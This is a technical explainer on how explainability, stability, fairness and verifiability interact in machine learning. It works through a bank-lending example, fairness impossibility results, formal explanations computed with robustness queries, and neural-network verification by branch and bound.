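# How explainability, stability, fairness and verifiability depend on one another in machine learning

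## The four properties and the ways they could depend on one another

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Besides accuracy, people want to know why a model gave a particular answer (explainability), whether the answer would survive a change in the data (stability), whether the model treats different groups alike (fairness), and whether anyone can check all this before the model is used (verifiability). Different research communities formed around each property, but how separate the properties are is an open question. If a bank makes its model fairer, the model might become less stable, or easier to explain, or neither.

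Researchers began to formulate this question around 2020. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, listed robustness, fairness, explainability and other properties that people now want from AI systems in addition to the older requirements of computer security, and called on researchers to explore the trade-offs among them. In the later version, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Wing also asks whether engineers would split their data differently if they were willing to trade one property for another. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, compared the available techniques for fairness, explainability, auditability and safety with some thirty policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups. Toreini and colleagues noted that such documents often miss the dependencies between their goals. For example, a measure against discrimination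 can leak private data. They left how to combine the properties as an open problem.

A group at Microsoft made a stronger claim on its *Reliable Machine Learning* project page, which is now archived. The group believed that there are "fundamental connections" between stability, fairness and explainability, and that any one of them is useless without the other two. A fair and explainable model that is unstable may stop being either when it is applied to a new population, and a stable, fair model that nobody can explain is hard to debug. These are good reasons to want all three properties, but they do not show that a model with one is more likely to have another.

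A bank's lending decisions can illustrate what each property means. The bank trains a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) on its past loans. The classifier computes a score from an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and missed payments, and the bank approves applicants whose score passes a threshold. An applicant is qualified if she would in fact repay.

### Explainability

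Explainability is the degree to which people can correctly determine why a model gives its outputs. The bank can get it by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree in which a refused applicant can trace her path from question to question. It can also keep an opaque model and run a separate algorithm afterwards to report which inputs mattered, or what change would have altered the decision. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call readable models interpretable and keep the word "explainability" for the after-the-fact methods; here the word covers both. The choice between them is contentious. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build readable ones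 instead.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a good example of the after-the-fact approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, since it needs nothing but the classifier's outputs. Suppose the bank refuses someone. LIME redescribes her application as a list of simple components that are either present or absent, such as "two missed payments" or "over five years in the job". It makes a few thousand variants by deleting components at random, feeds each variant to the bank's model and records the score. Variants close to the real application get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. LIME then fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, with room for only a handful of components, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, for a model f and an application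 x, LIME picks from a class G of simple models

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here π_x is the weight for closeness to x, L is the weighted squared difference between f and g on the variants, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier would fail on text from other sources.

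The two terms in the formula conflict, though. An explanation with three coefficients is easy to read but may misdescribe a model whose score curves sharply near the applicant, while one with thirty would fit better but be too hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. LIME also draws its variants at random, so a second run may not reproduce the explanation. LIME's designers thought the weighting made it fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result.

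### Stability

Stability is an umbrella term for behaviour that changes little when something else changes, and everything depends on what the something else is.

Adversarial robustness is the stability of a prediction under the worst small change to the input. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that receives a different, usually wrong, prediction. For example, invisible noise added to a photograph of a cat can make a model label it a lorry, and a trivial change in stated income can flip a loan decision. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Given a set S of permitted changes, such as moving every pixel by at most ε, an attacker looks for the change δ in S that most increases the model's loss, its measure of error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single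 step, replacing x with x + ε·sgn(∇L), where ∇L is the direction in which the loss grows fastest as the input changes. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the total change back inside S.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over examples x with correct labels y. In practice the training program takes a batch of examples, attacks the current model with them, keeps the correct labels, and updates the model on the perturbed versions instead of the originals. Then it takes the next batch. The cost is considerable, since every update requires a fresh attack.

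With this method, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a successor with 75.28% accuracy under a standard suite of attacks and 93.6% on clean images. But the method mostly protects against the kind of change the model trained on, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports. Rotating or shifting a picture can defeat state-of-the-art models, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and shifts of hue and saturation have pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 10% expected from guessing.

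Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when the bank trains its model on boom years and lends in a recession. The standard formal treatment, distributionally robust optimisation, considers the worst population rather than the worst change to a single input. Vidal and Ferry write it as minimising the expected loss under the least favourable distribution in some family around the observed one. A model that handles a trivial change in one applicant's income may still fail when a factory closes and incomes across a town halve.

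The training data can change too. If the bank drops a few records or corrects some wrong labels and then retrains the model, the same applicant may get a different answer. Properties other than accuracy can vary in the same way. Toreini and colleagues cite evidence that slight changes in the training set noticeably alter how much a model discriminates, so a fairness score may be unstable.

### Fairness

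Group fairness means equality across groups of some rate, such as approvals or errors. Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions, compares persons instead. Within group fairness a great deal turns on which rate the bank equalises. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and A = 0 or 1 for her group. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates:

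Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a bank could meet this by picking qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ. Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only those who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

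A stricter criterion, equalized odds, demands the same equality among those who would default as well.

How much profit a lender gives up for fairness depends on the definition of fairness, even for one lender and one dataset. Hardt and colleagues worked out lending policies from 301,536 American credit scores, assuming a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity across racial groups kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

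Some of these criteria cannot hold together at all. The dispute that made this plain concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, a criterion known as predictive parity. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds within any group:

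FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In lending, p is the base rate, the share of the group who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank refuses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The identity follows from counting. Out of N applicants in the group, the bank approves N·p·(1−FNR) who will repay. For each of them, it also approves (1−PPV)/PPV defaulters. Dividing the total number of approved defaulters by the N·(1−p) defaulters in the group gives the FPR.

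Now suppose the bank's PPV is 0.8 and its FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A would repay and only a fifth of group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
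| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |

This bank satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, but fails equalized odds and demographic parity. A would-be defaulter in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping PPV at 0.8, the bank would have to refuse 80% of the group's good borrowers. Raising group B's rate to 0.20 at the same PPV is impossible, because the bank would have to approve more good borrowers than the group contains. In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

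Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that of the people who score 0.7, seven in ten turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is almost perfect or base rates are almost equal.

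It is less clear how much this hurts in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites work on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the supposedly incompatible criteria once small disparities were acceptable. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not settle how much looser "almost equal" base rates may be than the tolerance on the scores. The impossibility of exact equality is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap a bank will face.

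### Verifiability

Verifiability is how feasible it is to establish, by proof or bounded checking, that a model has a stated property. Wing writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M has the property P given assumptions D about the data. The bank can ask whether the decision on every application on file stays the same when stated income changes by up to 2%, but whether its model "is robust" is too vague to verify. For fairness, it also has to specify which populations it means. Wing points out that a property needs to hold only for the data distributions the world might produce, and that specifying those is itself hard.

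The strongest way to verify a property of a model is to prove it. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it always determines whether the property holds. For many neural networks, an exact verifier can translate the whole network into a system of constraints and search it for a violation. Vidal and Ferry report that such methods work only up to a few thousand units, far below the size of most networks in use. A certified bound, which is an outer limit on how far the score can move, takes less computation. If the bound stays on the "approve" side of the threshold, the decision is safe. If it crosses the threshold, the decision may still be safe, because the bound may overestimate how far the score can move.

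An audit by queries is weaker still. Someone sends inputs to the model and looks for a violation. Finding one proves that the model lacks the property, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out violations on untried inputs. For group fairness, which concerns rates in a population, random sampling can give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Verifiability therefore also involves conflicting demands, because a complete verifier may never finish on a large network, while a fast one leaves some cases undecided.

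An audit may also examine the wrong data. Hardt and colleagues constructed two hypothetical lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score draws on race or a stand-in for it, and in the other it draws only on a feature such as wealth that happens to correlate with race. The scores, groups and repayments have exactly the same statistics in both scenarios, so no test that uses only these data can tell them apart.

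### What "dependent" can mean

One property may entail another by definition. Among fairness criteria, equalized odds entails equal opportunity because it includes the equal opportunity requirement. Entailments between different properties are rarer, but extreme cases exist. For example, a perfectly stable lending model, which makes the same decision for every input, approves everyone or no one and so satisfies demographic parity. Stability under small input changes does not guarantee demographic parity.

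The properties can also be linked computationally, when people use one to find out about another. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes explanations built from repeated robustness queries. A verifier checks whether the prediction can change when certain features vary. The method separates features into three groups, depending on whether the verifier proves that the prediction holds, finds a change that flips it, or cannot decide. Microsoft's case for "fundamental connections" also relies on computational links. Adversarial examples can be used to train models for robustness, to explain what would have changed a decision, and, when they alter only gender or race, to audit fairness.

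Properties can also exclude each other, as Chouldechova's fairness criteria do when base rates differ. Dai and Xiao distinguish conflicts within one concept, such as the impossibility of satisfying every version of fairness at once, from trade-offs between concepts, where limiting one quantity lowers the best achievable value of another. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes trade-offs between concepts to properties that require a model to ignore incompatible kinds of change.

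Properties can also be linked causally. Two properties may have a common cause. For example, a very large network is hard to read and hard to verify, and its size may account for both. Training for one property may also shift another. The best-documented shift is in accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or the nearest design. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the attack.

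The last possibility is correlation alone, where models that score well on one property tend to score well, or badly, on another. Bunzel's figures show how misleading it would be to infer causes from such a pattern. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the largest group average 87.5% accuracy on clean images, and the ten most robust of them average 93.7%. Across these models, the most robust are more accurate than average, yet the same models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of similar design. The leading robust models presumably also benefit from better designs and more data, which raise both robustness and clean accuracy, while adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy.

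Other inferences fail in similar ways. A proof that one property entails another shows that achieving the first is sufficient for the second, but not how partly achieving the first would affect the second. An impossibility theorem about exact equality does not rule out a change to the model that improves both criteria when both are far from met. An explanation method that uses robustness queries also runs on a fragile network, where its output will show that many features can flip the decision. If a network's size makes it both opaque and unverifiable, explaining it better does not make it easier to verify.

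## One logical question behind robustness, individual fairness and exact explanation

A bank may want to know whether a lending decision would survive a small change in the application, whether it depended on the applicant's group, and whether a proposed explanation of it is correct. If the bank wants exact answers, all three are the same yes-or-no question with different settings.

Let κ be the classifier and v the application. Pick a set S of features to hold fixed and a distance ε. Is there an input x for which

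x_i = v_i for every feature i in S, ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)?

Can the decision change if the features in S stay fixed and x stays within ε of the original input? A verifier returns either "yes" with an input x that changes the decision, or "no" with a proof that none exists. The distance can be the number of features that differ (Hamming distance), the sum of the sizes of the changes, or the size of the largest change.

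| What the bank wants to know | Features held fixed (S) | Meaning of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision robust? | None | Every input within ε gets the same decision |
| Did the applicant's group matter? | Everything except the group | The same applicant in the other group gets the same decision |
| Is this explanation sufficient? | The features in the explanation | Those features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are |

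For the questions about group and explanation, ε must be large enough for the free features to take any value. The group question tests one form of individual fairness, because two applicants who differ only in group should count as similar.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, so dropping any of them would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when only they vary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes them as answers to "Why?" and "Why not?". Methods like LIME don't guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a bank's decision that was consistent with both an approved and a declined application.

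### Two applicants

Suppose the bank looks at three yes-or-no features: a steady income (x1), no missed payments (x2) and more than five years in the current job (x3). It also records the applicant's group a, which is 0 or 1, and openly penalises group 1. It approves an application if

x1 + x2 + x3 − a ≥ 2

Applicant P has a steady income and no missed payments, is new to the job, and belongs to group 0. This makes P (1, 1, 0; a = 0), with a score of exactly 2. Without the steady income, P's score would be 1 and the bank would refuse. It would also refuse if P had missed a payment or belonged to group 1. More years in the job could only help. P's contrastive explanations are therefore {x1}, {x2} and {a}. Any set of features that guarantees approval must include all three, and these three are enough because they keep the score at 2 or more whatever x3 is. So P has only one sufficient explanation,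 {x1, x2, a}.

Applicant Q is (1, 1, 1; a = 0) and scores 3, one point more than needed. Changing any single feature does not get Q refused, but changing any two lowers the score to 1 and does. Each of the six pairs of features is therefore a contrastive explanation. Each of the four triples is a sufficient explanation, because fixing three features leaves only one that can change.

Changing only the group reverses the decision on P but not on Q. The explanation {x1, x2, x3} proves this for Q, since those three values guarantee approval whatever the group.

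Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, turned this into a general test for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, can reverse it. They proved that a decision is biased if and only if every sufficient explanation for it contains a protected feature. If some explanation contains none, its features guarantee the decision however the protected features change, so the decision is not biased. Conversely, if changing the protected features cannot reverse the decision, the other features together guarantee it, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient explanation with no protected features.

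An explanation of a fair decision can also show that the rule is unfair. One of Q's sufficient explanations is {x1, x2, a}. Because it is minimal, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 don't guarantee approval without a, so the bank must refuse somebody who has a steady income and no missed payments. That person must be in group 1, since x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and a = 0 guarantee approval. The refused applicant is (1, 1, 0; a = 1), who is identical to P except for the group. Darwiche and Hirth proved that, in general, a classifier makes a biased decision somewhere if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient explanation that includes a protected feature. An auditor who saw only {x1, x2, a} for Q could therefore conclude that the bank's rule is biased, but not that the decision on Q was.

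The size of the smallest contrastive explanation also measures robustness, because it equals the Hamming distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. This equality follows from a result that *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) derives from the definitions. The distance is 1 for P and 2 for Q.

### The hitting-set duality

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of them. P's sufficient explanation {x1, x2, a} is the only minimal hitting set of {x1}, {x2} and {a}. For Q, a set that leaves out two features misses the pair containing those two, so the minimal hitting sets of the pairs are the triples. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the triples are the pairs.

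This duality holds for every classifier. The proof uses only the fact that letting more features vary never makes it harder to change the prediction. Fixing a set S of features guarantees the prediction if and only if varying the other features cannot change it, which means that they contain no contrastive explanation. That is the case if and only if S includes at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. So the sets that guarantee the prediction are the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets. Conversely, varying a set of features can change the prediction if and only if the features outside it contain no sufficient explanation, which means that the set hits every sufficient explanation.

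The underlying theorem comes from Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults in devices. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) brought a version of it to machine learning, for rules that hold across all inputs rather than explanations of a single decision. At the bank, for example, "x1 = 1, x2 = 1, a = 0" guarantees approval and "x1 = 0, a = 1" guarantees refusal. An approval rule and a refusal rule must contradict each other on some feature, because otherwise an applicant could satisfy both. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) credits the duality for single decisions to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and others.

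The duality is useful because finding contrastive explanations and building the smallest sufficient explanation from them is often faster than searching for it directly, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out. A program can keep a list of feature sets that are known to change the prediction. It picks the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every set on the list, then uses a verifier to check whether fixing those features guarantees the prediction. If it does, no smaller explanation exists. If it doesn't, the program adds the set of features changed in the verifier's counterexample to the list and tries again. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applied this method to language classifiers and sped it up with batches of adversarial attacks that change very few features, since small sets narrow down the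 choice fastest. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes algorithms that find the smallest contrastive explanation, and others that list explanations of both kinds to score how important each feature is.

### Computing explanations with robustness queries

The proof of the duality holds for any limit on how far the free features may move, as long as the limit stays the same throughout. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, used this to connect explanations with ordinary robustness tools, which examine only inputs within some distance ε. A distance-restricted sufficient explanation is a minimal set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction for every input within ε. A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose changes can alter the prediction within ε. They proved that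 the explanations of each kind are still the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind.

Restricting the distance can shorten an explanation considerably. In the paper's example, a classifier outputs 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and the input is (1, 1, 1). With no limit on distance, only fixing all three features guarantees the output. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough, because x2 + x3 can then reach only 3, which is below the limit of 4. The explanation is shorter because it guarantees the output only for inputs within that distance. If no adversarial example exists within ε, the explanation is the empty set. For instance, Q's explanation at a Hamming distance of 1 is empty because no single change alters the output.

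Their simplest algorithm works with any sound and complete verifier that can hold chosen features fixed:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free the next feature and ask whether some input within ε now gets a different prediction.
3. If so, fix the feature again for good. If not, leave it free for good.
4. Once every feature has had its turn, the features still fixed are a sufficient explanation.

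This takes one robustness query per feature. The result is minimal because a feature stays fixed only if freeing it allowed a counterexample, and freeing more features later cannot remove that counterexample.

With no limit on distance and the features tested in the order x1, x2, x3, a, the verifier answers yes, yes, no, yes for P, which leaves {x1, x2, a}. For Q in the same order, it answers no for x1 and yes for the other three, which leaves {x2, x3, a}. If the program starts with a instead, Q's explanation is {x1, x2, x3}. The order therefore determines whether Q's explanation includes the group, although the group made no difference. An auditor should free the protected feature first, because the first query is then the fairness test, and if the answer is "no", the explanation will not include the group.

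Verifiers often run out of time, and the algorithm then keeps the feature fixed, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The explanation still guarantees the prediction, but it may contain unnecessary features.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero). They took three random inputs per network, set ε to 0.05 and 0.1, and allowed the verifier up to 4,800 seconds per query. Every explanation took five queries, and explanations took longer to compute with the larger ε. Earlier exact methods had handled networks with only about 20 ReLUs. Because these networks have only five input features, the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform on inputs such as photographs, which can need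 hundreds or thousands of queries.

Freeing many features at once would save queries but can be unsafe. In Q, each feature can vary safely on its own, but no two can vary together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with certified bounds. It calculates the most that each feature could take off the model's margin, meaning the predicted class's lead over the next-best class. It frees a whole batch if these amounts add up to no more than the margin, then recalculates tighter bounds and repeats. On a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier method. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, however, FAME's explanations were larger, averaging 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+. The paper also reports the first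 formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* tests networks with up to about 230,000 ReLUs, the largest of which had undergone certified training. For three images of digits, the standard kind of explanation averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours per image. The verifier timed out on all of those pixels without finding a counterexample, so nobody knows how many matter. The paper's remedy is to leave a feature free when the verifier cannot decide, so that later queries cover a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find. With this change, each image took 74 minutes, and the explanation split into 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 undecided ones. According to the paper, provably minimal explanations are feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, which rules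 out almost any image classifier in real use.

### Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Changing only the group compares applicants who are otherwise identical. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a more general definition of individual fairness. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which the model gives person x each outcome. The model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

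D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probability distributions. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. If the bank approves x with probability p(x), the condition becomes |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y). Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a loan.

A strict yes-or-no rule violates this whenever two similar people fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because their chances of approval are then 1 and 0. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow random decisions, so that the chance can rise gradually. Adversarial robustness has the same problem. If inputs vary continuously, any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary, and inputs close enough to it have adversarial examples however small ε is. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that attempts to certify a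 classifier as robust around every input are therefore bound to fail, but this doesn't rule out certifying the decision on one applicant.

Robustness and individual fairness both limit how much a model's outputs change with its inputs, so methods for one often work for the other. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) used randomised smoothing, a robustness technique that averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly as the input changes, and more slowly along features that receive more noise. This let them make models provably fair under a chosen weighted distance. Because a suitable distance is hard to specify in advance, they also asked under which distance a given model is already fair.

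*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) presents verifiers that try to prove that no two close, valid inputs are treated differently. The bank's query starts from a known applicant, whereas here both inputs can vary. This makes the search harder, but a proof also covers people who have not applied yet. The verifiers are sound but not complete, and they handle linear classifiers and some kernel-based ones (which draw curved boundaries).

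### Where the identity stops

A proof of robustness may reveal nothing about fairness, because the two properties need different measures of distance. Suppose the bank proves that no application's outcome changes when each feature moves by at most 0.05. P passes trivially, since yes-or-no features cannot move by 0.05, yet changing the group alone gets P refused. For fairness, the distance between P and the same applicant in group 1 should be close to zero, while a difference in missed payments may count for a lot. A distance meant to capture noise and typing errors need not weight features this way. Choosing the distance for fairness is a moral judgement, as is choosing which features to protect. If postcode stands in for group, a test that varies only the group will miss discrimination by postcode. Darwiche and Hirth include postcodes among their examples of protected features, but a verifier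 cannot decide which features the bank should protect.

Group fairness depends on the population, which the query does not include. Suppose everyone in both groups has Q's income, payment record and years in the job. The bank approves them all, since those in group 1 still score 2. If everyone instead has P's values for those three features, the bank approves all of group 0 and none of group 1. The gap in approval rates goes from zero to 100 percentage points without any change to the classifier.

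Dwork and colleagues found a link between individual fairness and demographic parity. If we match each person in one group with a person in the other, an individually fair model gives the two people in each pair chances of approval that differ by at most the distance between them. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by at most the average distance across pairs. The matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that average is called the earth mover's distance between the groups. Individual fairness thus implies approximate demographic parity if the groups are similar under d, but it permits a large gap in approval rates if they are not.

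Verifiers may also check applicants who cannot exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Izza and Marques-Silva note that tools based on automated reasoning treat every combination of feature values as possible unless someone supplies constraints. Without constraints, an impossible applicant can make a decision count as fragile or add an extra feature to its explanation.

Even a correct explanation may be too long to use, as a list of 452 pixels is. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats size as an important limitation of exact explanations and studies a weaker kind, in which the fixed features only have to make the prediction likely. It reports that short explanations of this kind are easy to compute for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers (simple models that treat features as independent within each class).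 For Q, fixing x1 and x2 leaves four combinations of x3 and a, and the bank approves three of them. If all four are equally common, the two features give a 75% chance of approval, and the explanation is one feature shorter than an exact one. The fourth combination, x3 = 0 and a = 1, describes the applicant whom the bank refuses only because of their group.

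## What makes a model easy to verify, and whether understanding it helps

The exact methods of the previous section all rely on a verifier, and they fail when it runs out of time. Large networks take longer to verify, but the time also depends heavily on how many neurons can switch on or off within the region of inputs that the verifier examines.

### How a verifier works through a network

Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLUs, neurons that add up their weighted inputs and turn negative sums into zero. If a neuron's sum keeps the same sign across the region of inputs being checked, the neuron is linear there, and a network of linear neurons is easy to verify. Undecided neurons, whose sum is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others, make verification harder.

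Take a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x − 2)
h2 = max(0, x − 3)
output = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose output reaches 1.25 and wants a proof that this never happens. The output is 0 up to x = 2, climbs to 1 at x = 3 and falls back to 0 at x = 4, so the claim is true. A graph shows this at once, but nobody can draw one for a network with thousands of inputs. A verifier proceeds in three steps:

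1. **Bound.** It works out a range for each neuron from the ranges before it. Here h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This is called interval bound propagation. The bound is loose because h1 = 2 requires x = 4, while h2 = 0 requires x ≤ 3.
2. **Relax.** It replaces the bent graph of each undecided neuron with straight-line limits. Between x = 0 and x = 4, h1 never rises above the line x/2, and h2 never falls below 0 or x − 3. The output is then at most 1.5, which it would reach at x = 3. This is better, but still not below 1.25.
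3. **Split.** It picks an undecided neuron and treats its two signs as separate cases. If x ≤ 2, h1 is 0 and the output can't be positive. If x ≥ 2, h1 is exactly x − 2, and the same limits on h2 give an output of at most 1. Both cases are below 1.25, which completes the proof.

If a case had stayed open, the verifier would have split it again on h2. This procedure is called branch and bound. Every split can double the number of cases, so twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million. Neurons with a fixed sign add no cases. If x can vary only between 2.2 and 2.8, the first neuron is always on and the second always off. The first step alone then gives the exact range of the output, 0.2 to 0.8. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided,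 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a verifier that could always decide quickly whether one exists could also be used to solve many other problems with no known fast algorithm. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". A single ReLU can test this clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, max(0, x3 − x1 − x2) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause, and two more per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, turns the whole formula into a verification task. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural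 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this annual competition uses 100 networks of this kind to catch faulty verifiers, because the right answers are known in advance.

But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical tasks are easier. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a widely used class of such problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

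### Training networks for the verifier

Xiao and colleagues changed the network instead of the verifier. They started from a small, adversarially trained network for recognizing handwritten digits. The verifier had an hour per image to prove that no change of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, would alter the network's answer. It succeeded on 19 of the first 100 images.

They first made the weights sparse, so that many were exactly zero and the verifier had fewer variables to handle. During training, ℓ1 regularisation penalised the total size of the weights, which pushed unneeded ones towards zero, and pruning then deleted those below 0.001. Further pruning removed ReLUs that were on, or off, for fewer than 10% of the training images. Finally, they added a penalty for undecided neurons. If a neuron's sum lies between l and u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + u·l), which approaches 1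 when the bounds have opposite signs and −1 when they have the same sign.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| And pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| And pruning of rarely used ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
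| And the penalty for undecided neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

Sparsity thus made verification feasible, even though the time limit for the later networks was two minutes per image instead of an hour. The penalty for undecided neurons made verification another 4 to 13 times faster, depending on the size of the permitted change, and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made verification 65 times faster but lowered accuracy by a full point.

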